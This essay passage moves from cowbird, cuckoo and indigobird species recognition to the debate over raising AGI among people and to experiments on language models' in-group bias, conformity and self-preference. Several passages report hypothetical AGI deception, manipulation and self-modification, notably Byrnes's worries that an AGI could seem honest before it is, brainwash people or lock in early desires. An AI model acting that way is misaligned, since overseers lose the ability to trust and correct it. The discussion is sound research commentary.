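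The hypothesis is that the call makes the bird learn as well as beg. Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) tested the learning part with canary song in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*. They avoided cowbird song because male cowbirds raised in isolation already sing something like it, which would have made learning hard to detect. They hand-raised seven males away from adult birds and, when the males were 70 to 80 days old, began playing them a canary song for an hour a day. Each time the song played, a chatter call followed it for three males and a dove's coo followed it for the other four.

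After 30 days, the three males that had heard chatter sang more like the canary than the other four did. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), the two groups overlapped, and even the better copies only modestly resembled canary song. Genes that regulate nerve cell growth were also more active in the hearing regions of the three males' brains.

The experiment on females had a stronger design, because all eight birds heard both kinds of pairing. For two weeks each female heard one canary song followed by chatter and another followed by a coo. Louder and colleagues then played her one of the two songs alone and measured gene activity in her brain. In songbirds, certain genes respond strongly to a new song and less as the song becomes familiar. All six genes that the researchers had picked as markers of familiarity were less active after the song paired with chatter,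 four of them significantly. Two of those four remained significant after a correction for measuring about 12,000 genes.

So the call made the birds learn whatever song came with it, even a canary's. The experiment does not show which birds they would have courted, because the females were too young for mating tests and the measurement required removing their brains. David White, a Canadian researcher who had doubted the password hypothesis when Hauber proposed it, told Inside Science that these results and his own work on the chatter call had persuaded him.

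An earlier brain study, *A neural basis for password-based species recognition in an avian brood parasite* (2017), found that chatter activated the hearing regions of male cowbirds' brains more than a control sound did. This evidence is less decisive because the birds had already lived in cowbird flocks and could have learned to respond to chatter there.

Birds that raise their own young may have something similar. In 2017 Wheatcroft and Qvarnström reported that collared and pied flycatchers moved as embryos to the other species' nests, and raised there, still responded more to their own species' song as chicks. In 2021 Bliard and others found that collared flycatcher nestlings responded to another species' song as strongly as to their own when that song began with their own species' alarm call. The call looks much like a password, though the researchers measured the nestlings' immediate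 response and not what they later learned.

*Female Cuckoo Calls Are More Effective at Attracting Breeding Male Cuckoos* (2025) reports that male common cuckoos approach recordings of their own species, and that female calls attract more of them than male calls do. These males were breeding adults, so the result cannot show whether they had learned the calls.

### Using its own feathers as a guide

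The only cowbird in a phoebe's nest can still see its own feathers. It could learn their colour and later look for birds that match, an idea Richard Dawkins nicknamed the "armpit effect". Hauber, Sherman and Paprika tested this in *Self-referent phenotype matching in a brood parasite* (2000) by changing the colour that a young cowbird would see on itself.

Researchers took 21 cowbird nestlings from the nests of song sparrows and phoebes and raised them by hand in separate cages, where they could hear other cowbirds but not see them. They coloured 14 of the birds black with a marker pen and touched them up every week. The other seven got ink only on the undersides of their wing feathers, which left them looking their normal grey-brown. At about two months old, each bird had six trials in a room with two caged adult females, one dyed black and one of normal colour. If cowbirds use their own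 appearance as a guide, the blackened birds should prefer the black female and the others the normal one.

Over all six trials, the young birds spent on average 44 per cent of the time they were near the females with the one that matched them, which is not reliably different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. But that share rose by 12 percentage points between the first three trials and the last three (p = 0.04), and the birds also became relatively quicker to approach the matching female. Hauber and colleagues put more weight on this change than on the overall average, because the birds had never seen the room before and needed time to settle.

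An average of 44 per cent and a rise of 12 points imply that the birds went from roughly 38 per cent to roughly 50 per cent. They stopped avoiding the matching female but ended near chance, without a preference for her. The dye did affect how their choices changed, which is some evidence that a cowbird's own colour influences its choices. Audubon's *Got Beef With Cowbirds?* treats the experiment as confirmation that the armpit effect exists in birds, but these results from 21 birds are not enough to confirm it.

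If the effect is real, it is closer to self-classification than most of what researchers have seen in animals, because the bird would be sorting others by their likeness to itself. But a cowbird would only need to remember a colour to do this, and it could do so without any idea that it belongs to a species.

### Company after the nest

Brood parasites may also get more early contact with their own kind than biologists used to think. Adult great spotted cuckoos, which lay in magpies' nests in the Mediterranean region, sometimes visit the young that magpies are raising. Soler and Soler (1999), in *Innate versus learned recognition of conspecifics in great spotted cuckoos Clamator glandarius*, recorded five visits to nests in the last days before the chicks left. They also 14 times saw adults keeping in contact with young that had left the nest, and twice saw an adult feed one.

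To test whether such company matters, Soler and Soler put cuckoo chicks in magpie nests outside the cuckoos' breeding range, where no adult cuckoo could visit or call. Chicks raised in pairs learned to recognise their own species, but chicks raised as the only cuckoo in the nest did not. Immelmann's finches ignored their nestmates' species when they chose mates, so nestmates seem to influence cuckoos more than finches.

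The result also counts against self-reference as a complete explanation, at least in this species, because a lone cuckoo chick could see its own feathers and hear its own voice, and these were not enough for recognition. However, the evidence of recognition was the cuckoos' company, not their courtship. Two chicks from the same nest might have stayed together because they knew each other, like Price and Tomlinson's pairs of lambs and kids, without recognising cuckoos in general.

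Cowbird mothers may also stay in contact with their young. When Hauber played chatter calls near phoebe nests in New York State, females predictably appeared where young cowbirds had recently left the nest. These females were probably often the mothers, because an earlier genetic study had found that females were related to the young cowbirds in their territories more often than expected by chance. In the laboratory, hand-reared juveniles that had never met a cowbird stayed closer to a female cowbird than to a bird of a host species. But they may only have been avoiding the host birds, which were more aggressive to them.

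Mothers cannot fully explain how young cowbirds find their own species, because in some populations the adults leave the breeding grounds before the young are independent. Louder and others tested in 2015 whether adults lead young cowbirds away from their hosts and found that the young left on their own. IFLScience describes them leaving at sunset to spend time with other cowbirds. A cowbird that leaves its hosts early has less time to learn from them, even if it finds no other cowbirds that night. Wild juveniles generally do not join cowbird flocks until they are at least 40 to 60 days old, and in some populations they may not learn songs from adults for up to a year.

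### Cowbirds that courted canaries

During that long delay, young cowbirds can learn to court the wrong species. In a study reported in 1995, Todd Freeberg, Andrew King and Meredith West had young cowbirds spend their first winter with canaries instead of cowbirds. In spring the males sang canary-like songs and courted canaries, according to All About Birds' *If Brown-headed Cowbirds are reared by other species, how do they know*. When released into an aviary with a mixture of birds, they ignored the other cowbirds, and the canaries ignored them. After spending the next winter with cowbirds, they sang and courted as cowbirds do. Indiana Public Media (2019) tells the story for a general audience.

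These cowbirds met the canaries only after leaving their hosts. Cowbirds therefore continue learning whom to court well after they leave the nest, whereas Immelmann's finches had mostly settled on a species by 40 days. The cowbirds also recovered after courting the wrong species for a full season, although a much shorter courtship was enough to fix a male finch's preference. Rejection by the canaries is unlikely to explain the difference, since rejection did not deter Immelmann's males.

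The experiment also limits the password hypothesis. These cowbirds learned canary song and courted canaries, which do not give the chatter call, so the call can direct and strengthen a cowbird's learning but is not necessary for it. Evolution has protected brood parasites from imprinting on their hosts, but through particular mechanisms that depend on the young birds meeting their own species in the following months. A cowbird develops normally if it finds a flock of cowbirds, but not if it finds only canaries, at least for a year.

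Protection against courting the foster species is weaker in some birds. The redhead, a North American duck, often lays its eggs in the nests of another duck, the canvasback, and Audubon reports that redhead males raised by canvasbacks courted canvasback females.

### Indigobirds and the songs of their hosts

Indigobirds, a group of small African finches, are the brood parasites whose mate choice most clearly depends on their hosts. Most species of indigobird use a single host species, usually a kind of firefinch. Robert Payne and colleagues found that captive young males learn their foster parents' songs and mimic them as adults. Young females learn the same songs and use them to choose both their mates and the nests in which they lay (Boston University's *Host-specificity and mimicry*).

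An indigobird raised by firefinches prefers other indigobirds that sound like firefinches. This keeps the species apart as long as females lay in the usual nests. If a female lays in the nest of a new host and the chick survives, the chick learns the new host's song and is cut off from its parents' population within one generation (Boston University's *Assortative mating*). Biologists think new indigobird species have arisen this way.

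Payne and Sorenson (2004), in *Behavioral and Genetic Identification of a Hybrid Vidua*, traced one such mistake through a male hybrid. His grandmother, an indigobird, had laid in the nest of a melba finch, the usual host of a related parasite, the paradise whydah. Her daughter grew up with melba finches, mated with a male paradise whydah that sang like them, and laid in a melba finch's nest. Her son, the hybrid, also learned melba finch song. Payne and Sorenson were able to work out the family history because he carried his grandmother's mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers.

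The daughter had therefore mated outside her species because of who raised her, as Kendrick's rams did, but not with a melba finch. The song alone cannot explain why, since melba finches sing it too. She must have used something else to tell a parasite from a host, perhaps looks or other calls. DaCosta and Sorenson (2014), in *An experimental test of host song mimicry as a species recognition cue*, note that male indigobirds give chatter calls as well as mimicking their hosts, but nobody seems to have tested whether those calls work as a password for young indigobirds.

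## The argument over raising an AI among humans, since 2008

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. A cowbird's unlearned response to one call helps to guide what it learns from other birds. Similarly, what a machine child learned from the people around it would depend on what its builders had put in beforehand. Writers on AI safety have argued since 2008 about how much the builders would have to put in.

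### The detached lever

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that AGI could be catastrophic, criticized a proposal he had often heard, that an AI be given kind, occasionally strict parents. He compared it to a television scene he had been told about, in which a captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it to his own ship, where it works. A real lever does nothing without the machinery behind it, so Yudkowsky called the mistake the detached lever fallacy. He argued that parental kindness likewise depends on machinery already in the child, which an AI would not gain just by being raised kindly.

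His argument starts with an analogy from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in the cold needs more genetic machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its hair growth. An onlooker sees only the cold and the coat, so attributes the coat to the cold. Similarly, a child who answers kindness with kindness is using a complicated inherited response, which evolved because it was useful among other humans. A programmer who knew how to build that response could more easily build an AI that was kind however people treated it, without the upbringing. An AI built only to maximise the number of paperclips would still pursue that goal after a loving childhood.

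Yudkowsky used creole languages as an example. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with full grammar, adding structure that nobody taught them. Viki, by contrast, learned to say only four words after years of speech lessons in a human home.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on how people raised it. Yudkowsky said that it would depend on how its programmers had made the child AI depend on its environment. He therefore objects to replacing design with upbringing, but his view allows upbringing to be part of a design. Another reader objected that a general learner does not need separate machinery for everything it learns. That is a good point about knowledge and skills, but a system could learn exactly what kindness is without wanting to be kind.

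### Copying the instincts first

In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues proposed giving an AGI basic human drives and then raising it in a family. They were writing about "neuromorphic" AGI, which would imitate the essential computations of the human brain. Its builders would first have to identify these drives, which operate before a child has concepts or language. Jilk and colleagues also suspected that a system might need drives towards social interaction to become intelligent at all, which would give builders a reason besides safety to include them.

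*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the main argument of Jilk and colleagues, that people already know a great deal about human drives and could use this knowledge to foresee dangers and plan the training. The review also reports the objection that an AGI only inspired by the brain may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. Jilk and colleagues replied that it will be hard to prove anything about any type of AGI. This is probably true, but it does not remove the danger. For example, a partial copy might have the human desire for status without the guilt that restrains it.

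Jilk continues to defend the idea in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay for a prize competition on the future of AI. He argues that no formula could capture human interests, and that people should model AGI on humans throughout and raise it much like a child in a caring environment.

One of his co-authors on the 2017 paper no longer thinks the approach is adequate, for two reasons. Human social instincts are hard to copy, so the AGI probably won't have them. And people who do have them are reliably decent only in the societies they are used to. Ordinary people have taken part in genocides because their peers did, because they feared for their families, or because they had convinced themselves that the victims were not really human. The second reason is more serious because it would apply even if the copying worked perfectly.

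A commenter under *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* argues that comparing AGI with people is justified for once, because an AGI is by definition a system that thinks and humans are nearly the only other such systems. The commenter adds that people who expected AI to be human-like also expected it to need a long education. But a long education may show only that there is a lot to learn, and is weak evidence that the learner will have human motives.

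### How much childhood counts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AGI that uses the same kinds of learning and motivation algorithms as the human brain. In his model of the brain, the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate reactions that reward some thoughts and punish others. He uses "social instincts" for the reactions that make people care about, fear or compete with each other. In his view, good values would come from suitable social instincts combined with suitable life experience.

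Byrnes disputes the idea that experience is enough by citing wolves and chimpanzees brought up in human families, and he also suggests trying it with a rock. He says the animal stories often end with somebody losing limbs. The chimpanzee Travis's attack on Charla Nash fits that description, although the hand-raised Budapest wolves stayed peaceful with visitors. Byrnes's point holds even without the injuries, since wolf cubs given almost constant human care were still warier of strangers than puppies were.

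Byrnes also doubts that childhood matters much because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its makers released it. They could choose its childhood, but they would not control the world it entered afterwards. Parents often shape a child's behaviour until the child moves to a distant city and finds other habits and beliefs more suitable. Byrnes therefore suggests starting from the assumption that childhood has no lasting effect, and that the AGI will settle into whatever suits its innate drives and the real world.

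He then qualifies this, noting that people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI might take irreversible actions before it had time to settle, and since code is easier to change than a brain, it might also rewrite itself to lock in its early desires. The animal evidence supports the qualification better than the starting assumption, because early preferences vary greatly in how long they last. Immelmann's finches kept theirs for years, while Price and Tomlinson's lambs and kids lost most of theirs within months.

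Byrnes thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it had the right instincts, but he doubts that it would be practical. Computer chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even a brain-like program that used only a ten-thousandth of that advantage would run a thousand times faster than a brain and live through twenty years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, that would take about 30 weeks, and a developer who skipped it would finish long before one who didn't. Ten copies could talk to ten people at once and pool what they learned, which would cut the time to about three weeks. Byrnes would rather have the system learn mainly by watching people, since a computer can play videos at any speed, but he says he does not know whether this would work.

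### A gosling as an algorithm

Byrnes used imprinting to practise explaining an instinct with this model. A gosling hatches without a concept of its mother, so its genes cannot simply connect that concept to a wish to follow. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in March 2025) proposes a three-part solution to this problem.

A detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like, and it must be very crude, since boots and boxes can set it off. Another part of the brain gives whatever the gosling is looking at a learned "mother" score. For a few hours after hatching, each time the detector fires, it raises the score of what the gosling is looking at. After that, the detector permanently stops changing the scores, and the gosling gets a reward for being near, and looking at, whatever scores highly.

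Byrnes describes this in words. As a standard learning rule, with *s* for the score (between 0 and 1) and *w* for the strengths of the connections that produce it, each firing of the detector would change the connections by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - s)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}$$

The change is large when the score is far below 1 and shrinks as the gosling learns. The learning rate, η, is positive during the window and zero afterward.

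He warns that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. His separation of an innate part from a learned part fits the evidence well, because removing the IMM impairs a chick's learning but not its attraction to a stuffed fowl. His idea that learning switches off permanently fits badly, because Salzen and Meyer's chicks came to prefer a new ball, which would be impossible if the learning rate η were zero. Bateson and Horn's network, which never stops learning, fits better.

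One reader raised a different problem. The score is attached to the concepts the gosling had on its first day, so a fixed score will become less and less accurate as learning changes those concepts. This might not matter to a goose, whose mother looks much the same all her life, but it would matter to an AGI whose makers had taught it early on to recognise kindness, for example, and which later came to understand the world in very different terms.

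Byrnes replied that brains may cope with such changes better than artificial networks do. If they don't, he saw no easy fix, because once the window closes there is nothing independent to check the score against. A rule that raised the score to 100 per cent whenever it reached 95 might keep it tracking the real mother, or might gradually fix it on noise. An adolescent goose could also stop using the score and stay with familiar geese for other reasons.

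By 2026 this had become one of two dilemmas that he describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If developers keep correcting an AGI's gut reactions with the same labels, it will eventually meet situations, such as new technologies, where the labels no longer match what the developers meant. If they stop, its reactions will lose their meaning as its understanding changes. The other dilemma is whether to lock in present values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, or leave them open. Locking them in would prevent moral growth and might prove brittle, while leaving them open would make it impossible to predict what the AGI will want. Where a choice is unavoidable, he now mostly favours continued correction and open values, as in human life and unlike in his gosling example.

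### In-group, out-group or neither

An AGI with social instincts might still not apply them to people. Byrnes discussed this online with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI. They imagined developers using a process like evolution to find an AGI's drives, in a simulation where many AGIs of similar power benefit from cooperating. Such AGIs would probably acquire instincts for dealing with each other. Byrnes thought it impossible to say in advance whether an AGI with the same drives, trained among people, would treat them as fellow AGIs, as outsiders, or as things to which social instincts do not apply.

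He expected the instincts to depend on rough cues that another AGI is present, which humans might or might not trigger. People's responses to animals are similarly unpredictable, since some people treat animals as companions and others run factory farms.

Cannell expected recognition to carry over from simulated humans to real ones. Such simulations would probably grow out of video games and contain realistic human characters, and an AGI that had lived among these characters would need an oddly specific detector to tell them from real people. He added that humans easily see minds in animals and even in objects.

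This is a reasonable argument that social instincts would apply to people at least to some extent, but it does not show whether people would count as allies or enemies. Soldiers in rival armies recognise each other as human and still fight, and the human characters in a game may be enemies.

The two also disagreed about how much is innate. Cannell thought that status-seeking and revenge develop from a few simple ingredients, chiefly curiosity, a drive to control one's surroundings, anger and empathy. Byrnes was open to this but suspected that there are many dedicated circuits, including ones for eye contact and disgust. If Cannell is right, developers have less to copy. But they agreed that empathy needs some purpose-built circuitry, that a system could be capable without it, and that it would be hard to get right.

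A reader of Byrnes's work suggested a more worrying rule. Human concern seems to fade with distance from ourselves, from apes to octopuses to microbes, and an AGI that inherited this pattern would be kind to other AGIs and indifferent to people. Byrnes doubts that similarity determines concern. Dogs can be nice to people and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs, and he doubts that dogs know what they are, at least in that sense. He thinks concern depends on simple cues. The face detector in the human brainstem, for example, seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. In an AGI, engineers could replace it with an ordinary image classifier that responds to whatever they choose, even if the AGI then found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

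If Byrnes is right, an AGI could care about humans without thinking of itself as human. The animal evidence supports this, since livestock-guarding dogs defend sheep and nothing suggests that they think they are sheep.

Even a good detector would not settle the matter. Byrnes points out in his 2026 notes that people also decide, without quite noticing, whom to empathise with, and often avoid empathising with someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about. He also worries that the wish for approval may keep people honest mainly because others could catch and shame them. An AGI far more powerful than humans would not need to fear that, and it could get all the admiration it wanted by brainwashing them. He argues both sides and concludes that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of mind, and not automatically.

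Byrnes suggests that developers could choose which people an AGI admires, an advantage over parents, who cannot choose their teenager's heroes. He is wary of relying on this, because an AGI that wants a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest before it becomes honest.

### Systems that already imitate people

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay was about a hypothetical machine. By the time he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, millions of people were talking to programs that had learned from human writing. On the book's website, they answered readers who asked whether developers could train an AI to act like a human or raise it like a child. Their answer, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, repeats that neither babies nor AIs are blank slates. It gives the example of the Soviet Union, which tried to educate people into perfect selflessness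 and failed because human nature reasserted itself. It argues that an AI in a human kindergarten would not respond as a child does, because a child's responses depend on how human brains work.

The page also argues in a footnote that an AI that imitates kindness need not be kind, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. The example shows that a trait can be imitated without being present, but drunkenness is an easy case because it has a chemical cause that a program lacks. For kindness, people need to know whether the behaviour would continue in a new situation where unkindness was advantageous, and the analogy does not help answer that. The Soviet example does not help either, because it concerns creatures whose drives were already human.

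Ali Minai, a computer engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks developers teach values at the wrong time. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he compares the usual method, which trains a model on enormous amounts of data and corrects its behaviour afterwards, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He proposes "developmental value learning", in which an AGI would learn in stages of increasing complexity and acquire values suited to each stage, as children do. By the end, it should find violating those values mentally intolerable. He also wants the AGI to have some innate features that make it teachable, so his plan avoids the detached lever fallacy, at least in outline.

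Minai's comparison with wolf children gives his case little support, since no one has established that any child was raised by wolves. His other comparison, house-training, is a better parallel. Puppies that met people early did accept them more easily, though Woolpy and Ginsburg later patiently won over adult wolves. Minai offers no experiment with an artificial system, and he has modest expectations of an early start. In his view, even deep training may fail under stress or bad influence, and a system that never stops learning could lose its "factory settings" by dilution or by deliberate choice. He would settle for an AGI that behaves acceptably almost always to almost everyone, which is about what people expect of a well-behaved human or a trained animal.

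### How far the animal cases carry over

| Animal case | What could apply to an AGI | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and chimpanzees in human homes | Upbringing does not remove the drives a creature already has | Their drives evolved for life among wolves or chimpanzees; developers influence an AGI's drives |
| Goslings that follow people | Early experience can decide whom a creature follows | The tendency to follow, unless someone builds it in |
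| Male lambs with goat mothers | Early care can point a drive at another species, even with its own kind nearby | The drive was sexual, and an AGI would have no mates |
| Cowbirds and the chatter call | One built-in cue can direct learning towards the right teachers | The cue leads cowbirds to their own species; an AGI's would have to lead it to another |
| Dogs compared with wolves | Selection can make animals readier to take to people | Domestication took thousands of years, with people in control throughout |

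The fostered lambs are the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to raise an AGI among people, and the wolves are the least. Both results fit if upbringing mainly determines whom a drive is directed at, while the drive itself has to be there already. But even the fostered lambs kept the aggression, climbing and calls of sheep. An AGI with several drives might likewise direct only some of them at people.

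The idea of a species is the hardest part of the animal comparison to apply to AI. Every cross-fostered animal had its own species to return to, and researchers could let it choose between that species and its foster species. The first AGI would have no species of its own, unless one counts other AIs, and it might have no reason to group itself with anyone.

### When an AI grows up

An animal becomes sexually mature, reaches its full strength, leaves its parents and becomes harder to teach, all at around the same age. In an AI, these changes may come at different times, and some may never happen.

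An AGI would certainly not reach sexual maturity. This weakens the case for raising one among humans more than its supporters seem to have noticed, because the most durable effects of fostering, in finches and rams, were on mate choice. The evidence for lasting effects on attachment, or on the company animals keep, is more mixed.

An AGI might become powerful much more suddenly than a chimpanzee becomes strong. Lucy was wrecking the house by the age of ten or eleven, but the Temerlins had had years to see it coming. A developer could give an AGI more computing power or better software in an afternoon. Its earlier good behaviour would date from when people could still stop it, and by Byrnes's argument about approval, good behaviour is least informative under those conditions.

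An AI's childhood also need not end, and it can be repeated. Immelmann could not put an adult finch back in the nest, but developers can retrain a system, or go back to a saved version and bring it up differently. They could also raise two identical copies, one among people and one without them. This would provide the comparison child that was missing in Kamala's case, with no differences in heredity to confuse the result. But anyone who obtained the system could also retrain it, and could undo a good upbringing as easily as a bad one.

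A family that raises a chimpanzee gets one adult, but developers who raised one AGI could copy it and release thousands, all with the same virtues and faults. The copies would be company for each other. The nearest animal parallel is Washoe's group of chimpanzees, who kept signing to each other when no people were there. This is limited evidence, because the group had only five chimpanzees, and they lived in captivity in a facility that humans had built.

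## Which side artificial agents take in experiments, since 2021

Nobody has yet raised two copies of an AI, one among people and one without them. The closest work is by a group at Indiana University that raises simulated animals in virtual chambers and tests them much as other laboratories test chicks. Other researchers put language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, into groups and record whom they favour. Neither kind of experiment is much like a childhood, because no one looks after the simulated animals and a language model's group may exist only as a sentence in its instructions.

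### Hatchlings that seek surprise

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, built ten simulated birds with no instinct to follow anything. Each bird saw through a camera on its head and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. One part of its brain, the world model, learned to predict what the bird would see next. Another part, the actor, chose its movements and received a reward whenever the world model predicted badly.

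At each step the world model turned the camera image into a list of 128 numbers, *x*. From this list and the bird's movement, *a*, it predicted the next list. The reward was in essence

$$r_t = \beta\,\lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\rVert^2 - c(a_t)$$

where the first term is the gap between the predicted list and the real one, β sets the strength of the bird's curiosity, and *c* is a small cost of moving. A bird that turns beside a blank wall soon earns almost nothing, because the world model learns how the wall will look. Another bird in view keeps the reward up, because it makes its own choices and is hard to predict. The actor therefore learned to approach other birds.

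After a million steps the researchers froze both networks to stop the birds learning, then measured how closely they gathered. They divided each bird's average distance to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the birds were scattered at random, so a score of 1 means no grouping and one near 0 means a tight cluster. The trained birds scored 0.22 and birds that moved at random about 0.85. In a virtual field with grass and trees, birds raised together scored 0.40, while birds raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored the others. Changing the size of the networks made little difference, but when the researchers cut β to a tenth of its usual value, the birds did not group.

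To test imprinting, the researchers raised each bird alone with one object that moved at random. They then offered the bird that object and another that differed only in colour or only in shape. For every object tested, the birds spent more than half their time near the familiar one.

Preferring the familiar object is odd for an animal whose only reward is surprise. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the end of learning. While the bird grows up, the moving object is the most surprising thing in the chamber, so the actor acquires a habit of approaching whatever looks like it. Freezing the networks ends the reward but leaves the habit. If learning continued, the world model would get better at predicting the old object, and the bird would approach the new one because it would be more rewarding. Lee and colleagues infer this from how the algorithm works, and they report no imprinting test with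 learning left on. Grouping did not depend on the freeze, since the birds were already gathering during training.

The freeze stands in for the sensitive period, but a programmer decides when it happens. It rules out the reversals seen in real chicks, as does Steven Byrnes's imprinting sketch. Byrnes's gosling, however, needs an innate detector for mothers, which these artificial birds did not have.

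Justin Wood, one of the three researchers, told the podcast Brain Inspired that such periods are almost unknown in machine learning. Engineers routinely stop a system's learning before release, but Wood meant a system that learns something early, closes that stage and builds the next one on it.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues found that a curious agent can get stuck in front of a virtual television that shows it unpredictable pictures. A curious agent raised among people might follow them because they were the most surprising things around, not for their company, and leave them for something more surprising if it went on learning.

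### Fish that prefer the colour they know

Lee, Wood and Wood reported in *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that agents raised together also imprint. The group then turned to fish to compare simulated animals with real ones raised in the same way.

In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) copied the tanks from two earlier experiments on zebrafish. Real zebrafish draw closer together over their first weeks, and the artificial fish did the same as they trained. Four different formulas for curiosity produced this result.

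In one of the zebrafish experiments, young fish lived for several months with companions of one of two colour types, and later preferred that type whatever their own. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange artificial fish in one virtual cup and four blue ones in another, froze their networks and let each fish choose between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most of the artificial fish spent almost all their time with the familiar colour, while the real fish spent about 62 per cent of theirs. When all eight artificial fish shared a tank, they sorted themselves by colour. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

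Unlike the real experiment, this one included no cross-fostering, since every artificial fish grew up with its own colour. Fostering might have given the same result, because a fish with a forward-facing camera presumably never saw its own body. For the same reason, the sorting is hard to read as self-classification, since the fish were joining the colour they knew, which was also their own.

McGraw and colleagues suspect that their artificial fish were more sociable than real ones because they had no competing drives, such as hunger or a need for warmth. They also point out that their results show curiosity is sufficient for social behaviour, but not that it is necessary. Chicks, for example, start with an attraction to heads and necks that no simulated bird had. In a talk scheduled for March 2026, Samantha Wood (2026) described extending the method by raising newborn animals and artificial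 ones in matched environments and giving them the same tests.

Nothing in these chambers treats an agent well or badly, so the experiments cannot test the claim that a kind upbringing would make an AGI kind. They do show that the companions an artificial system has early on can determine which companions it later chooses.

### Points for one's own group

In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tried his experiment on 64 language-model agents in two groups.

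An agent had to divide points between two others by picking one of 13 columns in a table. Columns at one end favoured the first recipient, those at the other end favoured the second, and those in the middle split the points roughly evenly. The three types of table, called double-penalty, equal-penalty and half-penalty, differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. Sometimes both recipients came from the same group, which showed how an agent chose when it could not favour one group over the other.

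When all the participants were agents, they shifted points towards their own group in all three types of table. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the shift disappeared, and the agents chose much as they did between two members of the same group. They were less restrained when they were unsure whether the others were really human.

Wang and colleagues think that the models learned the bias from human writing, and that a separate norm about humans holds it back. The results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the experiment measured choices and not their causes. Tajfel's work, which is standard in social psychology textbooks, was probably also in the models' training data, so they might have been reproducing his result. No people took part in the experiment, and the "humans" were only described in the prompt, the text that a model receives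 before it answers.

The agents treated these humans evenly, but that doesn't show that they saw humans as members of their own group. If they had, they should have favoured humans over an outsider, and the experiment did not offer that choice.

### Seven wrong answers

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani studied whose opinions a model follows. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone before them had. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer.

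The study tested 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025 and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label showed each participant's group. Without labels, the models switched 13.3 per cent of the time.

| Groups in the prompt | Switched to a wrong majority from its own group | Switched to a wrong majority from the other group |
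|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (no reliable change) |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% (no reliable change) | 6.9% |

The models followed participants labelled as AIs more than unlabelled ones, but they did not follow participants labelled as human any less. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for taking human input seriously. Alternatively, the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human already, in which case the human label added no information.

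The largest effect in the table comes from a meaningless label, Blue or Green. If models were acting on a settled view of what they are, the distinction between AI and human should matter more. Soffer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the sentence in the prompt makes a model place itself in a group or only links a label to an expected answer.

The researchers then had one of the seven participants give the right answer. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other group, the models followed the majority 21.4 per cent of the time on average, up from 16.7 per cent when nobody dissented. The rise was smallest when the dissenter was human, but the result is still worrying for anyone who expects one person to correct a group of AIs.

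Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this. They then switched only 6.7 per cent of the time without labels, and the differences between groups became unreliable, apart from small ones between Blue and Green.

Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source of the bias is human text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. Their best evidence is that Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models that had learned from text but had not yet been trained to act as assistants. A model can apparently pick up this bias from people without having a group or reputation of its own.

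### Whichever name it has

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether language models favour themselves. The researchers gave a model a list of good and bad words and asked it to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. A model with no preference would match good words to its own name and bad words to its rival's about half the time.

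On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through its programming interface (API), the preference disappeared. The website gives the model hidden instructions that include its identity, but the API test had none. The researchers then supplied an identity themselves, sometimes a false one.

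| What GPT-4o had been told | Favoured GPT over Claude | Favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website, with its usual instructions | 90% | 98% |
| Nothing | 51% | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| That it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

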